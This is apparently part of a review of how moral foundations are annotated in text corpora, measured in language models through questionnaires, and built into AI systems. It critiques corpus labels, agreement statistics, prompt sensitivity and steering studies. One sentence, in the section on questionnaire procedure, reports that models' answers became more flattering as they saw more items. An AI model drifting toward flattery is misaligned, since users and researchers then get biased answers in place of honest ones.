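Trager and colleagues adopted the 2023 division of Fairness for a corpus of 16,123 English comments from Reddit. The comments cover American politics, everyday life and French politics. Those on French politics are also in English and come from subreddits (discussion groups) such as r/europe and r/worldnews. Annotators could choose from the six foundations and Thin Morality, a label for moral judgments with no clear basis, such as "John is a good man".

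The annotation guide defines Equality more broadly than the MFQ-2 measures it. The guide's definition covers equal treatment of groups, with discrimination and prejudice as vices, whereas the MFQ-2 items are about money and resources. A comment condemning racism therefore gets the Equality label, though its writer might reject all six MFQ-2 items. Researchers who find more Equality in one group's comments can't assume that the group would score higher on the MFQ-2's Equality items.

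The guide also does not clearly separate the two concerns. It gives "injustice" as a typical Equality word, but it gives the new label Proportionality to an old tweet about people who get upset when others talk about injustice. Another of its Proportionality examples is a tweet calling for a "fair share of Wealth & Power", although someone who wants equal shares could use the same words.

Word lists also influenced this corpus before annotation began. Moral language is rare on Reddit, so the researchers scored every comment for its similarity to a list of typical words for the foundations and drew half of their sample from the top 5%. This sensibly avoided paying people to read thousands of irrelevant comments, but it also favored concerns already on the list, so comments about honor or ownership had less chance of being included.

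The annotators were undergraduates at a private American university. The team trained 27 for two months and kept the five who agreed best with the others and were most committed to the work. On average, the annotators were more liberal than other Americans and came from wealthier families. The team told them not to suppress their own judgment to reach agreement, but choosing people partly for their agreement probably still removed some legitimate differences of opinion.

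### Agreement and votes

Agreement is hard to measure when a label is rare. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 comments and each marks 60 as Proportionality, roughly its share in the Reddit corpus. Only 30 of these are the same comments. The annotators still agree on 940 comments, or 94%, mostly because both left them unmarked. A statistic called kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

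kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here, chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94² ≈ 0.887, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.47. A version of kappa adjusted for rare labels sets chance agreement at 0.5, which gives (0.94 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.88.

Trager and colleagues report both statistics, in versions for more than two annotators. Most of the kappas are low, while the adjusted values are medium to high. The researchers emphasize the adjusted values because ordinary kappa penalizes rare labels. That is a fair reason, but the adjusted value can overstate agreement. In the example, both annotators saw Proportionality in only 30 of the 90 comments where at least one did.

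In the Reddit corpus, a comment gets a label if at least half of its annotators chose it. Suppose three people read the comment about the nephew, and one chooses Equality, one Proportionality and one Thin Morality. No label reaches half, so the comment gets none. Under the old scheme, two of the three would have chosen Fairness. Dividing a foundation can therefore leave some texts about it unlabelled.

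*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) instead assigned a label if even one annotator had chosen it. By that rule, about 30% of the Reddit comments involve Fairness, according to figures in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026). By the majority rule, at most 14% have either Equality or Proportionality. Two studies of the same comments could therefore report rates of fairness discussion that differ by a factor of two.

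### What a classifier learns

Trager and colleagues trained several classifiers on the majority labels. The best was BERT, a fairly small language model from 2018, which they trained separately for each label.

| | Comments with the label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 1,325 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Proportionality | 983 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Precision is the share of the classifier's positive answers that match the annotators' majority, and recall is the share of labelled comments that it finds. F1 combines the two and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The Proportionality classifier missed two-thirds of the comments it should have found, and more than half of its positive answers were wrong. On the comments about French politics, its F1 was only 0.16.

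Two language models with about eight billion parameters did worse without training, scoring between 0.13 and 0.21 on Proportionality. Both are weak by current standards, and a stronger model would probably do better. But its score would still measure how well it predicts the votes of a few American students who used a guide that is unclear about the boundary between Equality and Proportionality.

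### Beyond English

*MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 tweets in Portuguese, English, Italian and Persian. Annotators marked whether each tweet was hate speech, gave tweets with moral content up to three moral labels, and highlighted the words that justified each label. They used the ten older labels, although Jackson Trager had also led the Reddit project, which used a newer set.

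The return to five foundations made the definition of Fairness confusing. The annotation guide defines it with the Reddit guide's wording for Equality, including "egalitarian treatment and equal outcome", and illustrates it with the MFQ-2 item about everyone earning the same. The guide no longer includes Proportionality. But the paper describes the opposite vice, Cheating, as exploitation, dishonesty or manipulation. A Fairness measure that adds the two labels together therefore partly combines praise of equality with complaints about cheating.

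The annotators were five graduate students, all native speakers of the language they worked on. Two of them labelled the Portuguese tweets and, after a discussion that settled some of their disagreements, reached a kappa above 0.60 in every category. The other languages had one annotator each, so nobody can calculate agreement for them. The topics also differ. The Portuguese tweets all come from the day in April 2020 when Brazil's justice minister resigned, and they contain a lot of Loyalty and Betrayal. This may reflect Brazilian morality, but a minister's quarrel with his president would produce the same result in any country.

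The researchers tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B with three kinds of prompt. F1 for detecting hate speech ranged from 0.61 to 0.84. For the moral labels, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.44, even though they accepted a match with any of a tweet's labels. Only five of the 24 moral scores were above 0.35, and all five were for Italian. The researchers conclude that language models have a limited capacity to reflect human moral reasoning. The scores are poor evidence for such a broad conclusion, because both models are now old and the "human" standard for three of the languages is one person's reading.

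Other teams have also built resources outside English, mostly with the old list:

- Cao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus*, had three students label 25,671 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo. Kappa ranged from 0.92 for posts about protecting animals to 0.45 for posts about people's livelihoods. The team argues that Chinese needs its own corpus partly because Chinese culture places more weight on "face", a person's standing in the eyes of others. Face is close to Honor, but none of the ten labels covers it.
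- Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, collected 11,503 German passages and labelled the values in those that use morality to support a demand. They have six foundations because they include Liberty, but they do not divide Fairness. The reported kappa of 0.71 is for whether a passage moralizes at all, not for which foundation it invokes.
- Skórski used the language model Claude to translate about 50,000 posts from the Twitter and Reddit corpora into Polish, for about $200, and kept the English labels with Fairness undivided.

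Skórski found that classifiers trained on the Polish versions did almost as well as those trained on the originals, with a typical gap of 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Translation therefore preserves the cues that the original annotators responded to. This doesn't show that Poles would label the posts the same way, and Skórski acknowledges that no native speakers relabelled them. The gap was largest for Authority, which Skórski attributes to differences in how Poles express authority. That explanation is hard to accept because the texts are translations of English posts rather than Poles' own writing.

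*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) presents a multilingual dataset of moral dilemmas and uses the newer list to describe the annotators instead of the texts. The annotators chose what to do in each dilemma and then filled in the MFQ-2, which gave each of them six scores. Researchers can use these scores to check whether people with different values read the same dilemma differently.

None of the main resources has a label for Honor:

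| Resource | Year | Language | Who chose the words or labels | Label set | Separate labels for Equality, Proportionality or Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Dictionary | 2009 | English | The theory's developers | Virtues and vices of five foundations, general moral terms | None |
| Dictionary 2.0 | 2019 | English | Frimer and colleagues | Virtues and vices of five foundations | None |
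| Twitter corpus | 2020 | English | Trained annotators | Virtues and vices of five foundations | None |
| Extended dictionary | 2021 | English | Crowd workers | Probabilities for five foundations | None |
| Reddit corpus | 2022 | English | Undergraduates at an American university | Six foundations, Thin Morality | Equality, Proportionality |
| Weibo corpus | 2024 | Chinese | Three undergraduates in China | Virtues and vices of five foundations | None |
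| MFTCXplain | 2025 | Portuguese, English, Italian, Persian | Five graduate students, native speakers | Virtues and vices of five foundations | None |
| Moralization Corpus | 2025 | German | Annotators trained in linguistics | Virtues and vices of six foundations | Liberty |
| Polish translations | 2026 | Polish | Nobody new; the English labels carry over | Five foundations | None |

### Converting between five labels and six

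Researchers who combine the Reddit corpus with older data usually merge Equality and Proportionality back into Fairness. This is easy if they merge each annotator's labels before counting votes. If they count first, they lose comments like the one about the nephew, where the annotators agreed that the issue was fairness but disagreed about which kind.

Texts labelled Fairness cannot be relabelled as Equality or Proportionality without reading them again. Suppose an old corpus has 1,000 posts labelled Fairness from each of two years, and each post is about either Equality or Proportionality.

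| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 700 | 300 |
| Proportionality | 300 | 700 |
| Fairness, as labelled | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Equality fell by more than half and Proportionality more than doubled, but the Fairness line is flat, so a researcher relying on it would report no change.

Dividing the posts by a fixed ratio would also hide the change. The ratio of Equality to Proportionality labels in the Reddit corpus is about 57 to 43, which would give 570 and 430 posts in both years. Even with the right ratio for 2015, randomly assigning 70% of the posts to Equality would label only 58% of them correctly (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

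A classifier does better but introduces its own error. If the BERT classifiers had the same recall on these posts as on Reddit, and no false alarms, they would find 392 Equality posts (0.56 × 700) and 99 Proportionality posts (0.33 × 300) in 2015. In 2025 they would find 168 Equality posts and 231 Proportionality posts. These counts show the reversal, but their total falls from 491 to 399. The researcher would wrongly report that people had become 19% less interested in fairness, only because Proportionality is harder to detect.

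Researchers can recover the trend by rereading a random sample of 200 posts from each year. This would show the share about Equality to within roughly six percentage points, easily enough to detect a fall from 70% to 30%. They would have to read all 2,000 posts only if they needed the right label on every one.

The Reddit corpus contains an example of what merging hides. It has about 1,770 comments from r/antiwork, a left-wing group critical of work, and a similar number from discussions of American politics in r/Conservative.

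| | Equality | Proportionality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/antiwork | 132 | 202 | 334 |
| r/Conservative | 200 | 84 | 284 |

Judging by the sums, the two groups discuss fairness about equally often. The separate labels show a large difference, in the opposite direction from the MFQ-2, where higher Equality scores go with left-wing views and higher Proportionality scores with right-wing ones. The labels record which concern a comment invokes, not what its writer values most. People in r/antiwork may often complain that workers aren't paid what their work is worth, and conservatives may complain of discrimination against them or argue about other people's demands for equality.

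It is also unclear whether Equality and Proportionality together cover the same posts as the old Fairness label. Trager and colleagues combined their Reddit classifiers' predictions for the two new labels and compared them with the Fairness labels on Twitter. The F1 was 0.35, while a classifier trained on tweets scored 0.82. Classifiers normally score lower on another platform, but for the other four foundations the drop was only 0.20 to 0.27. The relabelled examples in the guide suggest a mismatch too. One tweet, about crowds chanting "No justice, no peace", was changed from non-moral to Proportionality, so researchers who reread only the posts labelled Fairness would miss it.

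### Where honor and liberty end up

Suppose 100 posts condemn men who let a stranger insult their sisters. Annotators limited to five foundations might label 50 of them Loyalty, because the men failed their families, and 20 Purity, because the insults were sexual. They might leave the remaining 30 without a moral label because no foundation fits. The corpus would then exaggerate concern about Loyalty and Purity, and it would not distinguish the 30 unlabelled complaints from posts with no moral content.

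A wrong label or a zero does more harm than a missing label because it looks like a finding. If the annotators had never reached these 100 posts, an analyst would see blanks and could leave the posts out or ask someone to label them. A classifier trained on the wrong labels and zeros will also label honor as Loyalty, or as no foundation, in millions of new texts.

Something similar may have happened in MFTCXplain. It lists the words most characteristic of each label, and in Persian a common word for honor, *sharaf*, is among the top five for Loyalty. Version 2.0 of the dictionary put dishonor under Authority, so the same concern can raise the score of different foundations depending on the tool. The Persian evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one annotator and some of the tweets may have been about loyalty.

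Liberty is also classified inconsistently. Words for freedom are characteristic of Fairness in the Persian and Italian tweets, but when Llama labelled the Persian tweets, the word for freedom was characteristic of Care. The Reddit guide assigns Loyalty to a tweet that condemns voter suppression and mentions a father who fought for "freedom & democracy". The Persian words for revolution and strike are characteristic of the virtue Authority rather than the vice Subversion. The word list doesn't show what those tweets said, but people calling for strikes against a government are more plausibly resisting domination than showing respect for rank.

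A Liberty label picks up a recognizable pattern. Becker and colleagues found that Liberty and Fairness are prominent in German court reports, and that Oppression is more common in non-fiction books, many of which deal with war and history. They cite the theory's papers from 2009 and 2013 for their list of six foundations, though Liberty was at most a candidate in those papers. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* makes a worse mistake by describing the MFQ-2 as the old questionnaire with Liberty added. A developer who relied on it would expect a Liberty score that doesn't exist and miss the split of Fairness into Equality and Proportionality.

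The Thin Morality label helps only a little. It is the most common moral label in the Reddit corpus, with 2,414 comments, so much moral talk falls outside the six foundations or is too vague to place. But *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* counted it as zero for every foundation, which trains a classifier to treat such comments like non-moral ones. The label is also meant for judgments that give no clear reason, whereas the complaint about the insulted sister gives a clear reason that is not on the list. A better scheme would add a label for "another moral concern" and ask the annotator to name the concern in a few words, so that later researchers could find the posts about honor without rereading the whole corpus.

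## Giving moral questionnaires to language models

Researchers also give the questionnaires to language models and score the answers as they would a person's. This is quick and cheap, and the results look like human scores. But they are hard to interpret, because a model's answers depend heavily on how the researcher asks, and nobody has shown that the scales measure the same thing in models as in people.

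### From a statement to a score

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave the MFQ-2 to ten American and ten Chinese models and published their prompts. Each request began with an instruction to respond only with a number from 1 to 5. In some runs this instruction also included a persona, such as "You are from China". The message that followed explained the five numbers and presented one of the 36 statements. A model's answers to the same request can vary, so the researchers repeated every request 20 times and averaged the answers.

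Scoring works as it does for people, so researchers can set a model's Care score beside the average for Americans or Egyptians.

Researchers give moral questionnaires to language models for different purposes. Some use no persona, to describe the model's own tendencies, while others assign one to test how well the model imitates a group. Some instead ask the model to estimate how the average Nigerian would answer. Results on one task are weak evidence about the others, since a model can estimate Nigerian opinion accurately and still give very different answers when the prompt mentions no country.

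In an early study in 2023, Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues gave the MFQ-1 in English to GPT-3 and PaLM. They compared the models' scores with those of American samples and visitors to YourMorals.org, and used specially selected prompts to shift the models' scores. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) summarizes the study. Both models are long obsolete, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

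### Choices that change the answers

Small changes in presentation can alter a model's moral judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change them.

The order of the answer options also affects how models respond. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models the MFQ-1, a questionnaire on sexism and one on racism. When they reworded the items, most models changed their answers about as often as a comparison group of 150 Americans did. But when they reversed the order of the answer options, many models became inconsistent. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism questionnaire.

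Andersen and Dichas found that reversing the answer scale can change how far a model appears to be from people. They gave a Norwegian version of the MFQ-1 to six models and measured how far each model's five scores were from the averages of 1,282 Norwegians. Their measure, the squared Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to differences that are rare among people. Reversing the scale, so that 1 meant the strongest agreement, roughly halved the distance for two models, from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4-E4B and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. Andersen and Dichas had no way to tell which direction gave the right result, so they averaged the two.

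Researchers also have to decide how to read the answers. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compares models' ratings of short stories about wrongdoing with published human ratings. When the researchers read the answers from the probabilities the models gave to preset words, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.60 to 0.25 if the question was phrased negatively. When the models answered in free sentences, the correlation was 0.63 for both phrasings. Some of the apparent instability in models' moral judgments therefore comes from how researchers read the answers.

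The language of the questionnaire also affects models' scores, but the scores don't reliably match those of people who speak that language. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Care is fairly high in most languages, while the other four MFQ-1 scores vary widely. Meltem Aksoy (2025), as described by Haslett and colleagues, found that models scored higher on Care, Loyalty and Purity in Western languages such as French than in Chinese or Japanese. When models write out their reasoning first, the language of that reasoning has a separate effect. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports that the share of moral verdicts that flipped between English and Chinese conditions ranged from 15.6% for Claude to 36.5% for the Chinese model Ernie.

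Most of these researchers present each item in a new conversation, so earlier questions cannot influence later answers. This precaution is sensible, because *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models' answers became more flattering, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they saw more items. But people fill in the whole questionnaire at once and can remember their earlier answers, so the two procedures are not quite the same.

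### Why a scale that works for people may fail for models

A questionnaire is validated for a particular population. If people who value chastity also tend to admire virginity before marriage, a single disposition in those people may explain both answers. Across language models, the same two answers could be correlated for another reason, such as a tendency to choose high numbers.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two explanations with a simple equation:

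answer = m + k(trait − m) + bias + noise

Here m is the middle of the scale, and k is +1 for an item that someone high in the trait should accept and −1 for an item that such a person should reject. The bias is a tendency towards one end of the scale, whatever the item is about. Suppose two models rate statements about chastity from 1 to 5, so that m is 3, and leave out the noise:

| | Trait | Bias | "Chastity is an important virtue" | "Chastity does not matter" |
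|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Model B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Only the second statement shows that model A has no particular concern for chastity. The MFQ-2 has no statements of that kind, so both models would get the same Purity score.

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models questionnaires on personality and attitudes to risk. Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with the positive items of a personality scale agreed less with the reversed ones (correlations from −0.69 to −0.82). Among the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. The researchers estimated that bias explained 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number to every item.

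The researchers did not test the MFQ-2, so it is still unknown how much this bias affects moral scores. The bias may also be smaller in the strongest current models, since the ten proprietary models in the study were less biased than the open ones. But researchers cannot check this with a questionnaire that has no reversed items.

Claims of bias also need checking. An earlier audit reported that GPT-5.4 mini was far more inclined to agree than people are, with a shift of 1.29. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) attributes most of that figure to a scoring error. The human answers to the reversed items were already reverse-scored in the data file, but the model's answers were not. With consistent scoring, the shift was 0.21 standard deviations.

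Models may also differ in how readily they describe themselves as having experiences. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the scores. This dimension partly reflected how readily a model accepted statements about feelings and bodily sensations. This could affect scores on the MFQ-2, where one Care item begins "It pains me when I see someone". Training a model not to claim feelings might lower its Care score without making it less considerate towards users.

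Sometimes a model's answers don't depend on the content of the items. Three of the six models that Andersen and Dichas tested failed an attention check based on the questionnaire's two unscored items. Such models can still have average scores close to those of humans. On the Norwegian scale, which runs from 1 to 6, a model that averaged 3.5 on every item would score 21 on every foundation, and the Norwegian averages are 21.6 for Loyalty, 22.0 for Authority and 20.0 for Purity.

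The most practical test of validity is whether the scores predict what a model does. Jung and colleagues asked their models for advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager, and had GPT-4o judge which foundations the advice upheld. Models with higher MFQ-1 scores on a foundation gave advice that was at best slightly more in line with it. The comparison included only 16 models, and with so few, a correlation below about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. People's questionnaire answers are also a poor guide to their judgments of particular acts. Even so, asking a model for advice is a better way to find out what advice it gives than relying on its questionnaire scores.

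### A Liberty score that does not exist

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) asked six open models to answer the MFQ-2 as people from each of the 19 countries that Atari and colleagues had surveyed, 50 times per country. The models were small and large versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, all since superseded.

Münker describes the questionnaire's six dimensions as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. That is wrong, because the MFQ-2 measures Equality and Proportionality and has no Liberty items. Anyone who read only the description might cite the study as evidence about Liberty. The mistake doesn't seem to have affected the analysis, however. The appendix reprints the correct 36 items, and the item-by-item results appear under Equality and Proportionality. (The scoring key contains another slip, listing Care twice and leaving out Authority, but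 the results label the Authority items correctly.)

The conclusions have more serious problems. Münker reports the average difference between each model's answers and those of people in each country. Seven of the 114 figures are above 4, the largest difference possible on a scale from 1 to 5. Even a model that answered 1 to everything would be only 3.18 points from the Egyptian average of 4.18, yet the figure for Mistral 7B and Egypt is 4.79. There must be an error in the calculation or in the reading of the answers.

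Münker also concludes that the models represent Western countries better than others. But the average difference is 1.42 for the five African countries and 1.57 for the five European ones, and South Africa has the smallest of all. Japan does have by far the largest, at 2.97. A comparison with the human averages suggests a simpler pattern:

| Country | Human average, all six scores | Difference for Llama 3.1 8B | Difference for Mistral 7B |
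|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.18 | 0.62 | 4.79 |
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 0.86 | 3.74 |
| Ireland | 3.33 | 2.51 | 3.32 |
| Japan | 2.73 | 3.84 | 1.71 |

The more readily a country's participants agreed with the statements, the closer Llama's answers were to theirs and the further away Mistral's were. One would expect this if Llama gave high numbers for every country and Mistral gave low ones. The differences may therefore be weak evidence of whether either model accurately represents Egyptian or Japanese morality.

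Münker's third claim is that the models often fail to distinguish between the personas. This is true of Mistral 7B, whose answers differed significantly between countries on only two of the 36 items. The other five models' answers differed significantly on 21 to 34 items, so the results do not support the claim that models generally ignore the country they are given. These differences show only that the persona changed the answers, and the changes could still be too small or in the wrong direction.

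### Judging stories instead of statements

Liberty scores for models come from a different instrument. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) uses 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing that Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. Each describes an act that violates one foundation, such as Liberty, or merely breaks a social convention. In one Liberty description, a man tells his fiancée that she has to switch to his political party.

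Kirgis had 21 models from six companies, the newest from 2025, rate how wrong each act was on a scale from 0 to 4. Compared with the Americans in the 2015 study, the models on average rated violations of Care, Fairness and Liberty as more wrong, and violations of Loyalty, Authority and Purity as less wrong. The largest gap was on Loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train their models to value. In one of the Loyalty stories, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year, and a model trained to be candid might give that a low rating.

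Stories avoid some of the problems of self-description, because a model does not have to claim any feelings. But every item is still rated in the same direction, so a model that tends to give severe ratings would score high on everything. The models' ratings of Care violations rose and fell with their ratings of Purity and Authority violations, but only weakly with their ratings of Fairness violations.

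Kirgis also found that larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. Those ratings came from one American sample that is now more than ten years old, so the finding does not show that these models are less moral, or less like people in other countries. Comparisons between companies also need some caution, because Kirgis calculated the ratings of most OpenAI models and both xAI models from answer probabilities, and averaged repeated answers for the rest.

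### Looking for foundations inside models

Questionnaires and stories show only a model's output. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, instead examined the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They studied 14 open models, seven of them base models and seven the versions that companies had trained further to follow instructions.

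To find a "direction" for Care, they averaged these numbers over about 200 short scenarios involving Care, did the same for contrasting scenarios, and subtracted:

Care direction = average for Care scenarios − average for contrasting scenarios

They then measured how far other texts lay along each direction. In all seven base models, Reddit comments that annotators had labelled with a foundation tended to lie further along its direction than comments about social conventions. The separation was small to moderate, at 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped a great deal.

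Next they added the directions to the models' internal numbers while the models answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose steadily with the amount they added. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the internal numbers and observed the effect. It shows that models contain usable information about these moral categories, and that base models contain it before companies train them to behave in particular ways.

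Yu and colleagues go further, arguing that the separate directions support moral pluralism over Kurt Gray's view that all moral judgment is about harm. This doesn't follow, because they sorted the scenarios into five categories beforehand and so were bound to look for five directions. Scenarios about football, tennis and swimming would probably also yield three separate directions, without showing that sport has three foundations. Gray also doesn't deny that people describe incest and theft in different words. When the researchers broke the directions down into finer features, Care split into physical suffering and emotional distress, so the models' own categories need not match the theory's list. The original stories also include Liberty, but the team didn't build a direction for it.

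The team also averaged the MFQ-2's Equality and Proportionality scores into a single Fairness score, which can hide opposite changes in the two. Suppose that adding the Fairness direction raises Proportionality by 0.8 points and lowers Equality by 0.4. The combined score rises by 0.2, and the researchers would report slightly more concern for fairness, even though the model had moved towards proportionality and away from equality. This could easily happen, because some of the Fairness stories are about cheating, such as a student who copies a classmate's exam answers.

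### What "closer to Western respondents" means

Haslett and colleagues found that all 20 of their models answered the MFQ-2 more like Americans than like Chinese people, including the ten models made in China. They first removed each respondent's general tendency to give high or low numbers, a problem that affects Münker's figures. They then measured the similarity between a model and a person as the correlation between their answers across the 36 items.

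On average that correlation was only about 0.2, and it was 0.175 higher for Americans than for Chinese participants. Asking the models in the participants' own language raised it by 0.017, and giving them a persona from the participants' country raised it by 0.014. The researchers attribute the gap between the two groups to Care, which the models and the Americans rated highest and the Chinese participants did not. But leaving Care out shrank the gap by only about a third.

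Some of the lead could arise because Americans are easier to match. Suppose a model's answers correlate at 0.6 with the average American profile and at 0.6 with the average Chinese one. If a typical American's answers correlate at 0.5 with the American profile, and a typical Chinese participant's at 0.3 with the Chinese one, the model's expected correlations with individuals are

Americans: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

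Chinese participants: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

The model appears closer to Americans even though it matches both national profiles equally well. Something like this happened, since even the average Chinese profile was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. But the gap in similarity was larger for every model, so this is at most a partial explanation.

The study therefore gives good evidence that the models of 2025 answered this questionnaire more like one American sample than one Chinese sample. It can't show why; the researchers suggest English training data and training for harmlessness as causes, but tested neither. It also doesn't show that the models are close to Americans in any absolute sense, or that they would give Chinese users advice that conflicts with those users' values. The human answers were collected while Atari and colleagues were still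 selecting items for the questionnaire. Their later test of whether averages are comparable between countries included neither China nor the United States.

### Purity and underestimated countries

In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the moral norms of 48 nations and compared the estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people. According to Dolan (2026) in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the researchers asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer each item, ten times per item, and ran similar tests with Llama and Gemini models. The models overestimated the moral concerns of countries such as the United States and Canada and underestimated those of countries such as Nigeria and Morocco. They underestimated Purity and Equality in most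 countries. The pattern persisted when the researchers collected new data in nine countries and questioned the models in the local languages.

These results show that the models predicted survey answers badly, which is reason enough not to use them in place of real participants. It is less clear whether they also misjudged how much people care about each foundation. Suppose a model estimates Egypt's Purity score at 3.5, when the published average is 4.19. The model may have underestimated Egyptians' concern for purity, or it may have judged that concern correctly but failed to account for respondents' tendency to agree with statements in general, which may have raised all of Egypt's scores.

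Purity needs the most care because it was the only MFQ-2 scale whose averages failed the test of comparability across countries. The word is also vague, and *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* cites a review that distinguishes nine meanings of it. If a model appears to misjudge Purity in Ghana, its answers may reflect a different meaning from the one participants had in mind, and the participants may not all share one meaning either.

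### Checks for the reader

Anyone who reads a study of this kind can check most of the following in a few minutes:

1. Look at the printed items, not only the description of them. Neither the MFQ-1 nor the MFQ-2 can produce a Liberty score, and a single Fairness score from the MFQ-2 means that someone has merged two.
2. See whether the main result holds when the researchers reverse the answer options and reword the items. If they tried only one version, small differences between models mean very little.
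3. Find out whether the models passed an attention check, and how the researchers treated refusals and unreadable answers.
4. Compare the largest reported difference with the length of the scale. Then subtract each country's and each model's overall average, and see whether the pattern survives.
5. Check who the human participants were, when they answered and in which language. "Humans" often turns out to mean one sample of Americans.
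6. Ask how well people from a country match one another. If half of a national sample predicts the other half poorly, a model cannot be expected to do much better.
7. For country comparisons of Purity, look for results on individual items, or for averages adjusted for unequal intercepts.
8. Note the exact models and the date of the test. A result for GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 says little about models released two years later.
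9. If the researchers draw conclusions about how a model treats its users, see whether they observed it doing anything besides filling in the questionnaire.

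## Systems that represent human values with a fixed set of dimensions

Developers also build moral foundations into AI systems. They predict what people will find harmful from foundation scores, train models to respect particular foundations, and keep profiles of what users or whole populations care about. Each system can represent only the concerns on its list of foundations.

### What developers use foundations for

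Foundations can serve as features, or inputs to a prediction. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were. The raters also completed the 20-item MFQ-1 and questionnaires on other traits, such as empathy. Their traits and demographic details explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, while features of the requests explained 27.3%. A rater's moral profile therefore can't replace information about the request, though it may help with borderline requests, where people disagree most.

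*Just a strange pic* (2025) examines how people judge the safety of AI-generated images. Raters whose comments expressed Care, Equality or Purity gave higher harm ratings. Proportionality was not among the concerns linked to higher ratings, so a single Fairness label would have combined Equality with a concern much less useful for explaining the ratings.

Foundations can also be targets for training. In *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026) trained five copies of a language model, one for each of the original foundations. All five answer the same question, another model breaks their answers into short moral claims, and a scoring procedure chooses which claims to combine. On one question they report in detail, the best single copy scored 0.858 for similarity to an answer that people had revised, and the best combination scored 0.866.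 The gain is small, and with 104 combinations to choose from in each round, one might beat the best of the five copies by luck.

Wu and colleagues leave out Liberty because researchers still disagree about its status. That is a fair reason, but the theory's developers had already divided Fairness three years earlier. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, trained models on the same collection of labelled replies but used six foundations, including Liberty. Their models could therefore learn from a reply labelled only as Liberty, which would belong to none of Wu and colleagues' five copies.

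Steering changes a model's internal numbers while it runs, without retraining it. When Yu and colleagues steered models along directions for the five foundations, the models' answers about general values and their own political views shifted too. A developer who turns up Loyalty may also get a model that describes itself as more conservative. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) suggests one reason for such side effects. The directions for six foundations, including Liberty, overlapped with an average cosine of 0.26, so moving a model one unit along one direction also moves it about a quarter of a unit along another.

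The third use is to describe people. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) tests whether a program can use 2,691 people's Facebook posts to predict if they score high or low on each foundation. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, had a model invent 93,312 people with different combinations of religiosity, national pride, trust and seven other traits. They then had a model answer the MFQ-2 as each person and compared the results with scores a language model had assigned to the traits. Since language models produced both sets of scores, agreement between them would be weak evidence about real people.

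Andersen and Dichas used the averages of their Norwegian sample as a target for the models. Telling the models to answer as an adult Norwegian, without mentioning the foundations, brought the three that passed the attention check 44% to 77% closer to those averages. Steering worked badly, flattening the whole profile instead of changing one foundation at a time. Yu and colleagues' steering may have worked better because they averaged over many scenarios to build each direction, while Andersen and Dichas used a single pair of contrasting prompts.

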